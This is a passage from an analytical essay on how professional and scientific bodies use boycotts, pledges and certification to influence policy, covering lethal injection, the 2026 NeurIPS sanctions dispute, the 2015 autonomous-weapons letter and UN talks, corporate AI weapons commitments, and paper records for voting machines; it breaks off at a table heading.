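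A refusal has more effect when a court requires a particular kind of expert. In February 2006 a federal judge allowed California to execute Michael Morales with its usual drugs only if an anaesthesiologist was present to check that he was unconscious. Two anaesthesiologists agreed, but withdrew shortly before the execution when they learned that they might have to intervene if Morales woke up. The state could not find a substitute in time and called off the execution. It has not executed anyone since, mostly because of long legal disputes and a governor's moratorium in 2019.

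State law can also take away a professional body's power to punish. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board, which licenses doctors, said it might discipline any doctor who did more than attend an execution. The state's prison department sued, and in 2009 the state Supreme Court ruled that the board could not punish doctors for taking part, because state law required a doctor to be present.

The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body that certifies specialists, was harder for states to overrule. In 2010 it adopted the AMA's position and warned that anaesthesiologists who took part in a lethal injection could lose their certificates. A doctor who lost a certificate could still legally practise but might lose a hospital job, and states could not restore the certificate.

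The effects of this threat are largely unknown. The board does not appear to have revoked any certificate for this reason. That could mean that anaesthesiologists obeyed, that few had ever taken part, or that the board never learned who did, since many states keep the identities of execution staff secret. States could also use paramedics, nurses or doctors from other specialties, none of whom needed the board's certificate.

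Executions in the United States fell only slightly, from 46 in 2010 to 43 in each of the next two years, and they had already been declining since 1999. A drug shortage also better explains many of the delays in this period. In January 2011 Hospira, the only American manufacturer of the anaesthetic that most states used, stopped making it, and states had to look for other drugs. The board may have kept all anaesthesiologists from taking part in executions without reducing the number of executions.

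### The IEEE and Huawei

The clearest disputes over recognition in computing have been about who may take part in research. IEEE and NeurIPS are based in the United States and must follow its sanctions and trade rules, but some of those rules are hard to apply to reviewing and publishing papers.

This problem is older than the current rivalry with China. In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from countries under a trade embargo. The reversal let IEEE journals continue to review and edit papers from countries including Iran and Cuba, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

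In May 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Chinese technology company Huawei. IEEE then told its journals that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers, although they could still submit their own. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main computing society, suspended cooperation with IEEE's Communications Society, and some Chinese researchers resigned from IEEE editorial boards. IEEE lifted its restriction within days.

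The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) attributes the reversal to strong opposition from Chinese academics. IEEE said it reversed course because the Commerce Department had clarified that the export rules did not cover peer review. Both explanations may be true. The protest gave IEEE an urgent reason to settle the question, and the department's answer allowed it to lift the restriction legally. If the department had said the rules did apply, IEEE could not have lifted the restriction, no matter how many Chinese editors resigned.

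### Four days in March 2026

On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook for its next conference, in which it said that the NeurIPS Foundation could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. According to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), this was the first time the conference had explicitly tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions.

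The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers many sanctions lists. Baptista reported for Reuters that earlier restrictions had applied only to the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which the Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers. The broader wording appeared to exclude Huawei and other large Chinese technology companies.

NeurIPS had a lot of influence over these researchers, but it also depended on them. In 2025, papers from China outnumbered those from the United States at the conference for the first time, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. NeurIPS could lose reviewers as well as papers in a boycott.

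CCF acted first. On 25 March it asked all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it (Zhan, 2026, *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*). It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals if the rule remained. Many Chinese universities use this list to judge researchers' work, so removal could have made a NeurIPS paper count for less in hiring and promotion, even for researchers who did not belong to CCF.

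The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, went further two days later. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST said it was no longer accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would redirect the money to domestic conferences or to international ones that respected the rights of Chinese scholars. It also barred applicants for CAST projects from listing NeurIPS 2026 papers among their representative achievements.

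These measures were narrower than some news reports suggested. CAST withdrew recognition only for projects it funded, and it did not forbid submissions. It said it would still recognise the academic influence of NeurIPS papers if China's national societies had evaluated them fairly. A researcher who needed neither a CAST grant nor its travel money lost little directly, although employers might have taken the statement as a sign of what the authorities wanted.

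NeurIPS reversed the policy later the same day, 27 March, and apologised. It would again bar submissions only from organisations on the SDN list. This still restricted submissions from China, because the list includes about 873 Chinese entities, according to Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

### A boycott or a lawyer's mistake?

The timing suggests that the boycott worked. But NeurIPS (2026) said that it had linked to the wrong sanctions tool because of a miscommunication between the foundation and its legal team, and that it never meant to exclude more people than it had to. If that is right, NeurIPS would have corrected the handbook once it noticed the mistake, even without a boycott threat.

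The explanation is plausible, because the broader rule went further than the law required and the corrected one matched what NeurIPS had done in earlier years. A conference also has little apparent reason to deliberately exclude some of its largest contributors and former sponsors when the law does not require it. But an organisation that has just given in to a boycott has an obvious motive to call its original decision a mistake.

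A mistake can explain why the rule appeared, but not why NeurIPS withdrew it after only four days. Protest probably explains much of the speed, and NeurIPS thanked the community for raising the problem. It is less clear whether the threats of lost funding and recognition had any effect beyond that of the complaints. Researchers outside China had also objected. The Transmitter reported that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to any of the listed institutions, announced on 26 March that she would not review for the conference.

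CAST announced its measures only hours before the reversal, and NeurIPS may already have been discussing a correction with its lawyers. CCF's call came two days earlier, so it is more likely to have influenced the decision. The foundation's emails from that week would show when it found the error and whether its directors discussed the boycott. Without them, the case is good evidence that protest can get a mistake corrected quickly, but weak evidence that a boycott can make a conference give up a rule it wants to keep.

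The protest also did not change the law, so NeurIPS still had to follow US sanctions. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born researcher at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could have stated in the handbook whether they had asked the Treasury for exemptions. The 2004 ruling on journals suggests that such a request could succeed. The eligibility section in a later version of the handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) only refers readers to US State Department guidelines.

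### Did Chinese researchers stay away?

CAST did not restore recognition immediately after the apology. The Wire China reported in April that CAST still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers, and CAST appears not to have announced a change since. CCF's threat applied only if NeurIPS did not correct the rule, so CCF had less reason to act once the rule was gone. An undated Shanghai Jiao Tong University page, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, lists NeurIPS in CCF's top category with its 2026 deadlines. This is only weak evidence that CCF kept the conference on its list, because the university may have written the page before the dispute.

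One researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that deciding whether to submit was difficult, partly because co-authors at other institutions had different priorities. Another, who had previously helped run the conference's reviewing, said many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that submitting would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. This second-hand account comes from an anonymous source who spoke before the May deadline, so some of those colleagues may have submitted after all.

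There appears to be no published count of Chinese papers at NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on 6 December. Chinese institutions have not withdrawn completely. NeurIPS lists a tutorial chair from Peking University on its organising committee, and NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes Tie-Yan Liu as the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China. But a few prominent people are weak evidence about thousands of ordinary authors, who may depend much more on Chinese funders.

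Once the list of accepted NeurIPS papers is complete, anyone could estimate the boycott's effect by comparing NeurIPS with ICML, whose 2026 deadline was in January, before the dispute. Chinese research in the field has been growing, so a comparison of NeurIPS in 2025 and 2026 would be misleading on its own. Suppose the share of papers from mainland Chinese institutions rose by five percentage points at ICML between 2025 and 2026 but stayed the same at NeurIPS. The boycott might then have reduced the NeurIPS share by about five points.

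Some evidence from another conference suggests that losing CCF's approval does not keep authors away. CCF had downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), but Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers to it in 2026, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, though visa problems prevented some from attending. A downgrade is a milder penalty than removal from the list, and submissions might have grown faster without the downgrade. Still, CCF's opinion seems to have been only one consideration for authors who could gain international recognition elsewhere.

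### Whose aims does this power serve?

A body that can withhold funding or recognition can use that power to serve a government as easily as its profession. CAST is not independent of the Chinese state, and Tang reported that its condemnation of NeurIPS also expressed confidence that China would become self-reliant in science and technology. Reuters described the dispute as part of a wider contest in which China and the United States try to use state power to influence each other's advanced technology. NeurIPS was itself using its control over publication to enforce American sanctions.

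In the first few days, the Chinese government and Chinese researchers had largely the same interests. The rule threatened to exclude researchers because of where they worked, and colleagues elsewhere also thought it unfair. The weeks after the apology are a better test, because CAST kept its penalties after NeurIPS had dropped the broader rule, so Chinese authors who wanted to attend now risked being penalised by their own professional body. National scientific bodies, including CAST, also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive, according to a scientist quoted by The Wire China.

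CAST may have kept the penalties for reasons other than national policy. It might not have trusted NeurIPS to keep the new wording, or might have wanted to deter other conferences from trying the same thing. Some researchers agreed that China needed alternatives. Lijun Wu, a member of the conference's organising committee, wrote that Chinese scientists could not always tie their fate to other people's rules. But a researcher who stays away for fear of looking disloyal is responding to a threat, whatever most colleagues privately think of NeurIPS.

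The APA's history shows the same danger in a country where professional societies are formally independent. If Hoffman was right, the Pentagon influenced the 2005 guidelines through APA officials and members who worked closely with it. But ordinary members could organise a referendum against the policy, and an outside investigator could examine the APA's emails. These checks took ten years to produce a ban that had any effect at Guantánamo.

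The later version of the NeurIPS handbook refers authors to the American government's restrictions and also includes the conference's own rule against accepting research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". The foundation can enforce either rule by rejecting a paper, much as ICML rejected papers over reviewers' use of AI, but the author can still publish the research elsewhere.

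## The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons and what followed

In July 2015, AI researchers published an open letter asking governments for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Unlike NeurIPS, which can reject a paper on lethal weapons, they had no means of enforcing this request. More than eleven years later there is no ban, although many more governments now want binding rules. Some of the signers also made promises about their own work, and it is easier to check whether they kept them than whether the letter influenced diplomats.

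### What the researchers asked for

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales presented the letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, helped organise the letter and collected the signatures.

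The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones if people make all the targeting decisions.

The researchers mainly argued that autonomous weapons would be cheap. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would not need materials that are hard to get, so once a major power developed them, they would spread to other armies and then to terrorists and warlords. The researchers also had a professional motive, writing that most of their colleagues had no interest in building such weapons and did not want others to tarnish the field by doing so.

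The letter has 34,378 signatures. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed when it was announced, including 14 current and past presidents of organisations such as AAAI and IEEE's robotics society. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that campaigns for a ban, later counted 2,981 researchers and 17,190 other people, so about 15% of the signers at that point worked in the field.

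Signing the letter did not commit anyone to anything. Russell told Communications of the ACM (2015) that a person could in theory develop AI weapons, for example to defend a country against an AI attack, and still argue for a ban without contradicting themselves. The signers' later work therefore does not show whether they meant what they signed.

### The largest societies stayed out

The presidents signed as individuals. ACM, IEEE and AAAI appear never to have taken a formal position for or against a ban. IEEE came closest with *Ethically Aligned Design*, guidelines it began publishing in 2016. The guidelines recommended meaningful human control over weapons, but IEEE presented them as the views of the volunteers who wrote them, not its own. ACM's magazine printed an argument for a ban and one against it in December 2015.

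Some smaller societies signed the Future of Life Institute's 2018 *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. They include the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, the Brazilian Computer Society and the Swedish, Italian, Canadian, Polish and Portuguese AI societies. ACM, IEEE and AAAI are not on the list of signatories.

The large societies were probably cautious because many of their members work for armies or defence companies. But they could have held a vote of their members, as the American Mathematical Society did over missile defence. Most of the AI researchers in Zhang and colleagues' survey strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons, so a motion limited to those weapons might well have passed. A vote would also have been better evidence of professional opinion than a list of people who chose to sign the letter.

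### Objections to the letter

Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), who share the signers' unease, criticize the letter in detail in *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”*. They argue that the letter's definition is obscure and trace it to a 2012 US Defense Department directive. The directive covers weapons that, once someone has activated them, choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", and it explicitly includes weapons that a supervisor can override. The letter mentions neither activation by a person nor supervised weapons, so a reader cannot tell whether a supervised weapon would be legal under the ban.

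Walsh had defended the vagueness when the letter came out. He told Communications of the ACM that diplomats always bargain over definitions at the last minute, and that an imprecise letter would leave them room to do so. He also admitted that some "fire and forget" missiles already looked autonomous. Vagueness is a reasonable tactic for a petition, but it meant that people who disagreed about which weapons to ban could all sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for any particular treaty.

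Ganascia and colleagues also doubted the letter's claim that autonomous weapons were feasible within years. A machine would have to tell fighters from civilians when nobody wears a uniform, and judge whether an attack was proportionate. They thought these problems might delay such weapons indefinitely. The letter's forecast has held up better. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that by November 2026, armed drones that can strike targets independently had been used in a few conflicts, though not on a large scale. The critics assumed that armies would wait until the weapons could follow the laws of war, but armies may use them sooner.

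Ganascia and colleagues also dispute the letter's account of the arms race, arguing that if only major powers can afford to develop autonomous weapons, the weapons will not also become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". But a technology that is expensive to invent can still be cheap to copy, particularly if most of it is software, and they concede that others might replicate some of these weapons easily.

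They are more convincing about history. The letter's signers compared themselves to chemists and biologists, who they said had broadly supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons. That comparison works only for recent decades. Ganascia and colleagues reply that chemists invented the gases of the First World War, and that the ban came from public horror at their use. They don't mention that the American Chemical Society helped keep the United States out of the Geneva Protocol for half a century.

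A 2012 Pentagon directive required senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before the military developed or fielded them, and it let other kinds go ahead without that review. The critics' weakest objection to a ban is that the directive made one unnecessary by imposing a ten-year moratorium, when it imposed no moratorium at all.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues for building the weapons because robots could follow the laws of war more reliably than frightened or angry soldiers. Ganascia and colleagues doubt this too, since nobody knows how to write those laws as precise instructions. Even if Arkin is right about well-designed robots, his argument doesn't address the signers' main worry, which was who else would get them.

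A treaty would also need a way to detect cheating, which the letter does not discuss. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical and differ only in their software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research, including new methods of verification. Diplomats probably need this research more than another signed letter.

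### The talks had already begun

Countries discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members were discussing them well before the letter.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | The US Defense Department issues its directive on autonomy in weapons |
| April 2013 | Non-governmental organisations launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
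| November 2013 | CCW countries agree to discuss the subject |
| May 2014 | Diplomats and experts hold the first CCW meeting on it |
| April 2015 | They hold a second meeting |
| July 2015 | Researchers publish the open letter |
| December 2016 | CCW countries set up a formal expert group |
| December 2021 | A CCW review conference ends without a mandate for treaty negotiations |
| December 2023 | The UN General Assembly adopts its first resolution on the subject, by 152 votes to 4 |
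| November 2026 | The next CCW review conference agrees to "elaborate" an instrument |

The letter therefore did not put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda. Walsh's stated aim was more modest, to "help move the UN talks along". Researchers had more influence on the agenda before 2015. A small group of academics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and the committee helped start the 2013 campaign. In October 2013 the committee published a call by more than 270 computing experts for a ban, which got much less attention than the 2015 letter.

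Support for a ban grew after the letter. Five countries backed one at the first CCW meeting in 2014. By the December 2016 conference there were 19, and by April 2018 there were 26, according to Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*. But the campaign was lobbying the same governments throughout these years, so the increase is weak evidence of the letter's effect. Few of the 26 had large military AI programmes. China, the main exception, made clear that it wanted to ban the use of autonomous weapons but not their development.

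In August 2017 the heads of 116 robotics and AI companies published a second letter, after the new expert group had to cancel its first meeting because some countries had not paid their dues. The group met that November, in a session it had scheduled before the letter came out. The letter may have embarrassed a few governments without changing the timetable.

In September 2018 the European Parliament voted 566 to 47 for a resolution calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Its preamble cites the 2015 letter, the companies' letter and the 2018 pledge. Members of the parliament clearly thought that experts' names would strengthen their case, but the preamble does not show that the letters changed any votes, and the parliament does not negotiate arms treaties. The UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to invite views from the scientific community, along with industry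 and other groups.

The letter probably also helped give its organisers a lasting role, though the Future of Life Institute has campaigned and paid for lobbying ever since. The institute was only a year old when it hosted the letter. By September 2026 it was helping governments prepare for a UN conference, and that month it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross and others, where ministers called for treaty negotiations to begin in November.

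### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Jurist reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported or were open to a binding agreement. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its 128 parties.

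The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus, so one country can stop a proposal even if most others support it. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing law already governed autonomous weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the text. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the details come from delegates' reports of closed meetings, but the outcome it describes matches other accounts.

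- On Thursday evening, delegates were still considering "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- That night, supporters of a treaty offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still said "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both.
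- By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final decision gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. Governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief described it as a glass half full or half empty. Tegmark, who had helped to organise the 2015 letter, complained that governments had only agreed to talk for a 14th year.

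The group made some progress, since it can now draft a whole instrument, while its previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate "elements" of one. But a country that blocked the word "negotiate" can block a binding text in 2028 just as easily.

The CCW decides by consensus, which makes it hard for a letter like this one to change the law. Persuading a 99th government to support a treaty adds very little if Russia and the United States still refuse, whereas in an ordinary vote each new supporter would bring the treaty closer. Blocking a treaty, as the American chemists did in the 1920s, is much easier.

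American policy also moved away from the researchers' position after a change of administration, though their arguments had stayed the same. The United States voted for the General Assembly's 2023 resolution, but in November 2025 it joined Russia and three other countries in voting against a similar one in the assembly's disarmament committee, where 156 countries supported it.

Supporters could still write a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines in 1997 after the CCW had failed to ban them, and they would have enough votes to adopt it. Russia and the United States, which are among the countries most able to build autonomous weapons, would probably stay out, as they did with the landmine treaty. The treaty might still make the weapons less respectable, which was part of what the researchers wanted.

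### A promise about their own work

The 2018 pledge committed its signers to more than the letter had. They promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone else who did. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed when the Future of Life Institute announced it at that year's IJCAI in Stockholm. The individuals included Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Jeffrey Dean, then head of AI research at Google.

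The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) now has 5,218 signatures, about 15% as many as the 2015 letter. This gap does not show that people avoid texts that bind them, because most of the letter's signers did not work in AI and had no weapons work to give up, and the letter got more publicity. The gap may be small among researchers alone.

The count of organisations is slightly inexact because the published list includes two companies twice and one entry that reads only "founder". Most of the organisations were unlikely to build weapons anyway, since they include an order of nuns, several peace groups and many small software companies.

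For most signers, the pledge was easy to keep. Conn explains that it does not cover drones under human control, or autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons. A signer could write vehicle-recognition software for a remotely piloted drone without breaking the pledge, even if the army later used the same software in an autonomous drone. By comparison, the physicists who refused missile-defence money in 1985 gave up all research funding from that programme.

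Nobody appears to have studied what the signers did next. Even a careful study would find few clear breaches, because the pledge covers so little and much weapons work is secret. Some signers had also taken the same position before the pledge. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company that signed in 2018, had publicly promised not to build autonomous weapons in August 2014, almost a year before the open letter.

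### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's leading universities, opened a military AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. A Korean newspaper reported that the centre would join "the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Walsh organised a boycott signed by more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell. They promised not to visit KAIST, host its staff or work on its projects until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

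KAIST replied within hours, according to NDTV. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said the university had no intention of developing such weapons and promised not to do research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The boycott had 56 signatories when the researchers ended it on 9 April, five days after announcing it.

The timing is good evidence that the boycott produced the promise. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) quotes the signers as writing that they had already asked for assurances and received none. After this private request failed, they publicly threatened a boycott and got the promise almost at once.

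It is much less clear that the boycott changed any research. Shin said that KAIST had never planned to build autonomous weapons, and the newspaper may have described the centre inaccurately. The centre stayed open, kept its partner and still planned to work on command systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, aircraft training, and object recognition and tracking. The last of these would be useful in an autonomous weapon. The researchers had no right to inspect the centre, and nobody seems to have published a check on its later work.

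The 2015 letter contributed more directly to this boycott than to anything in Geneva. Walsh cited its warning of an arms race, and the boycott's text repeats some of the letter's phrases. Several people signed both. Because of the letter, Walsh had an argument that colleagues already accepted and a list of people who might act on it.

Fifty-six signatures were enough, as eleven had been for the biologists in 1974, because KAIST wanted to work with the people who signed. Hanwha would have been harder to pressure, since an arms company does not need visits from foreign professors. The boycott was also short, so probably hardly any signers lost a project or cancelled a trip.

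### Google's promise and its removal

In June 2018, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. They were broader than the researchers' pledge because they also covered weapons under human control. They came out about six weeks before the pledge and two months after thousands of Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme.

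The petition is therefore the most likely cause. Some of the employees may have read the 2015 letter, and several Google researchers had signed it, but Maven was not an autonomous weapon and the employees had an immediate grievance against their own company. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes the early successes of AI activism to a shared culture and to the bargaining power employees had because companies were competing for scarce talent. A letter could strengthen that culture, but it does not increase employees' bargaining power.

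In February 2025 Google removed the commitment on weapons. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge, explained the new principles in a blog post with another executive, James Manyika. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

Google did not break the pledge by removing the commitment, because it can sell the Pentagon many things that are not lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind is still listed as a signatory. But Google needed no customer or regulator to agree to the removal, which shows how little outsiders can rely on a promise that a company can withdraw on its own. The employees who later resigned over Google's Pentagon contracts were objecting to decisions that the 2018 principles might have prevented.

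### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let the US military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without a human decision. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. Anthropic kept its limits in 2026, and a $200 million contract collapsed as a result.

Besides cancelling the contract, the government labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, told federal agencies to stop using its products and told military contractors not to do business with it. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company. She found that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, not a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The ruling still left the Pentagon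 free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This was probably the separate, narrower case that Fortune's *Judge* (2026) had described in August as pending in Washington.

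Anthropic's second limit resembles what the researchers asked for in 2015, but there is no sign that the letter caused it. The company was founded in 2021, and its reasons differed from those in the 2018 pledge, whose signers thought that a machine should never decide to take a life, however reliable it was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence.

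The dispute also shows that when one company refuses the Pentagon's terms, another can take its place. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said that the agreement contained similar limits, so Anthropic's refusal may have made those limits easier to obtain. Other companies may equally have learned from the refusal to avoid arguing publicly with the Pentagon. Tegmark responded at the time that safety should not depend on a company's internal policy and that legislators should write such limits into law.

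### Military money for AI research

Military funding for AI kept growing after the letter. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) cites figures showing that US defence spending on AI nearly tripled between 2022 and 2023, and that the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing for 2024. Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre of AI research, received 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon.

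This growth does not prove that the letter failed, since its signers did not ask anyone to refuse or cut military funding, and they wrote that AI could make battlefields safer. Spending also depends on wars, rivalry with China and what AI can do, and any effect of a letter would be tiny by comparison. But there is no evidence that the letter reduced funding or directed it away from autonomous weapons.

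Widder and colleagues examined how the Pentagon describes the academic research it wants to fund. They collected 7,187 documents from its calls for proposals between 2007 and 2023, and used software to find ones about AI to read closely. Many calls for "basic research", which is supposedly done without a particular use in mind, mention the battlefield. One such programme offered money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things". In a call for weapons research, the Air Force sought software that recognises targets and passes information about them to weapons.

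They argue that the label of basic research lets academics avoid thinking about how an army will use their work. This could help explain how so many researchers can oppose autonomous weapons while the field takes so much military money. A researcher who improves object recognition in general is not building a weapon, and can sign the letter and the pledge with a clear conscience. Carnegie Mellon similarly classed an autonomous military vehicle called Crusher as non-weapons research, because the university had not put any weapons on it.

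The documents describe what the Pentagon hoped to buy but do not show who applied or who won. Widder and colleagues chose them for close reading and did not try to measure how common each kind of language was. Their study therefore cannot show whether signers of the letter became less willing to accept Pentagon funding.

It would be fairly easy to check whether signers did less military-funded research after the letter, because academic papers usually name their funders. A researcher could use the same matched comparison that would test the Elsevier boycott, counting the military-funded papers of the roughly 3,000 AI and robotics specialists who signed in 2015 and of similar colleagues who did not, in the five years before the letter and the five years after.

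## Computing societies and public policy: voting machines, face recognition and encryption

The researchers who signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons predicted how such weapons would affect the world. In other policy disputes, computing experts have often made the narrower claim that a product cannot do what officials expect of it. Officials can seldom check such a claim themselves, so experts may have more influence on these technical questions than on moral ones. Experts took collective positions on voting machines, face recognition and encryption, but governments widely adopted their advice only on voting machines.

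### Why a voting machine needs paper

After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress gave the states more than $3 billion to improve elections and replace punch cards and lever machines. Many counties bought touch-screen machines that stored votes only in computer memory. In early 2003, Santa Clara County, California, was about to spend $20 million on them. According to Verified Voting's *Resolution on Electronic Voting*, the Stanford computer scientist David Dill and several others testified against the machines. Dill then began circulating a resolution that demanded a paper record each voter could check.

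A touch-screen voting machine uses the same software to display the voter's choice and to store it in memory. If that software is faulty or malicious, it can display one candidate and record another, and the voter, who sees only the screen, can't tell. A recount would not reveal the error because it reads the same memory.

Testing the machine beforehand does not solve the problem either. The resolution, which Scoop reproduced, gives the example of a programmer at the manufacturer who programs the software to move a few votes from one party to another, but only during a real election. Volkswagen's engineers later fooled emissions inspectors with software that similarly behaved differently during tests.

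Banks can trace errors because they record who paid whom, but voting machines cannot keep such records because ballots are secret, as Dill explained to Stanford Magazine. A paper record avoids this problem because the voter reads it before leaving, the software cannot alter it afterwards, and officials can count it by hand.

Manufacturers could not defend paperless voting machines by pointing out that nobody had proved fraud, since the machines might leave no trace of it. In *Senate Rules Committee Testimony of David Dill* (2005), Dill told senators that the debate should be about whether anyone could independently check an election, not whether fraud had occurred.

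But a paper record protects an election only if voters read it and officials count some of it. In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan ran a mock election with machines they had rigged to print one wrong choice on each ballot. Only about 7% of participants reported the error without being prompted. Some experts also disagreed with the resolution. VotersUnite, a site that collects material on election problems, carries an article in which Ted Selker of MIT supports a verifiable record but has concerns about requiring paper.

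### From the resolution to state rules

Saltman (2003) traces the idea to the computer scientist Rebecca Mercuri, who had recommended it several times before Dill did. It probably spread faster in 2003 because counties were about to spend large sums on machines they would keep for years.

An early Government Technology report, *Computerized Voting Systems Pose Unacceptable Risks*, put the number of signers at 88. About a year later, more than 1,600 technologists and 53 elected officials had signed. Local politicians soon took up the demand. In June 2003, Pirie (2003), a supervisor in neighbouring Santa Cruz County, asked the board to have the county clerk report on the risks of paperless voting.

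The clearest link between the scientists and a decision is in California. After they raised the problem there, the secretary of state, Kevin Shelley, appointed Dill to a task force on touch-screen voting in 2003. That November, Shelley adopted the scientists' remedy and ordered that all such machines have a paper record by 2006. Nevada required one in time for the 2004 election.

These decisions had other influences besides the resolution. In July 2003, computer scientists from Johns Hopkins and Rice Universities published a study that found serious security flaws in a leading voting machine manufacturer's software. The Congressional Research Service's *Election Reform and Electronic Voting Systems (DREs)* (2003), a briefing for Congress, opens with that study. Research and advocacy came from the same small field at the same time, so it is hard to know how much influence the signatures added.

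On 25 August 2004, after California and Nevada had acted, ACM's Council approved a statement in favour of paper or another physical record. In *ACM Statement on Voting Systems*, Grove (2004) reports that nearly 4,600 members gave their opinion and 95% agreed. The respondents were a small part of the membership, and members with strong views were probably more likely to respond. ACM's statement cannot have influenced the first two states, though it may have helped to persuade others.

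Elsewhere, voting machine failures had a more obvious effect. In November 2004, a machine in Carteret County, North Carolina, lost more than 4,400 votes, more than the margin in a statewide race. The state required paper records the following year. In 2006, about 18,000 voters in Sarasota County, Florida, cast touch-screen ballots that recorded no choice in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. Florida decided in 2007 to return to paper ballots.

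### How American elections moved to paper

| Presidential election | Use of paper |
|---|---|
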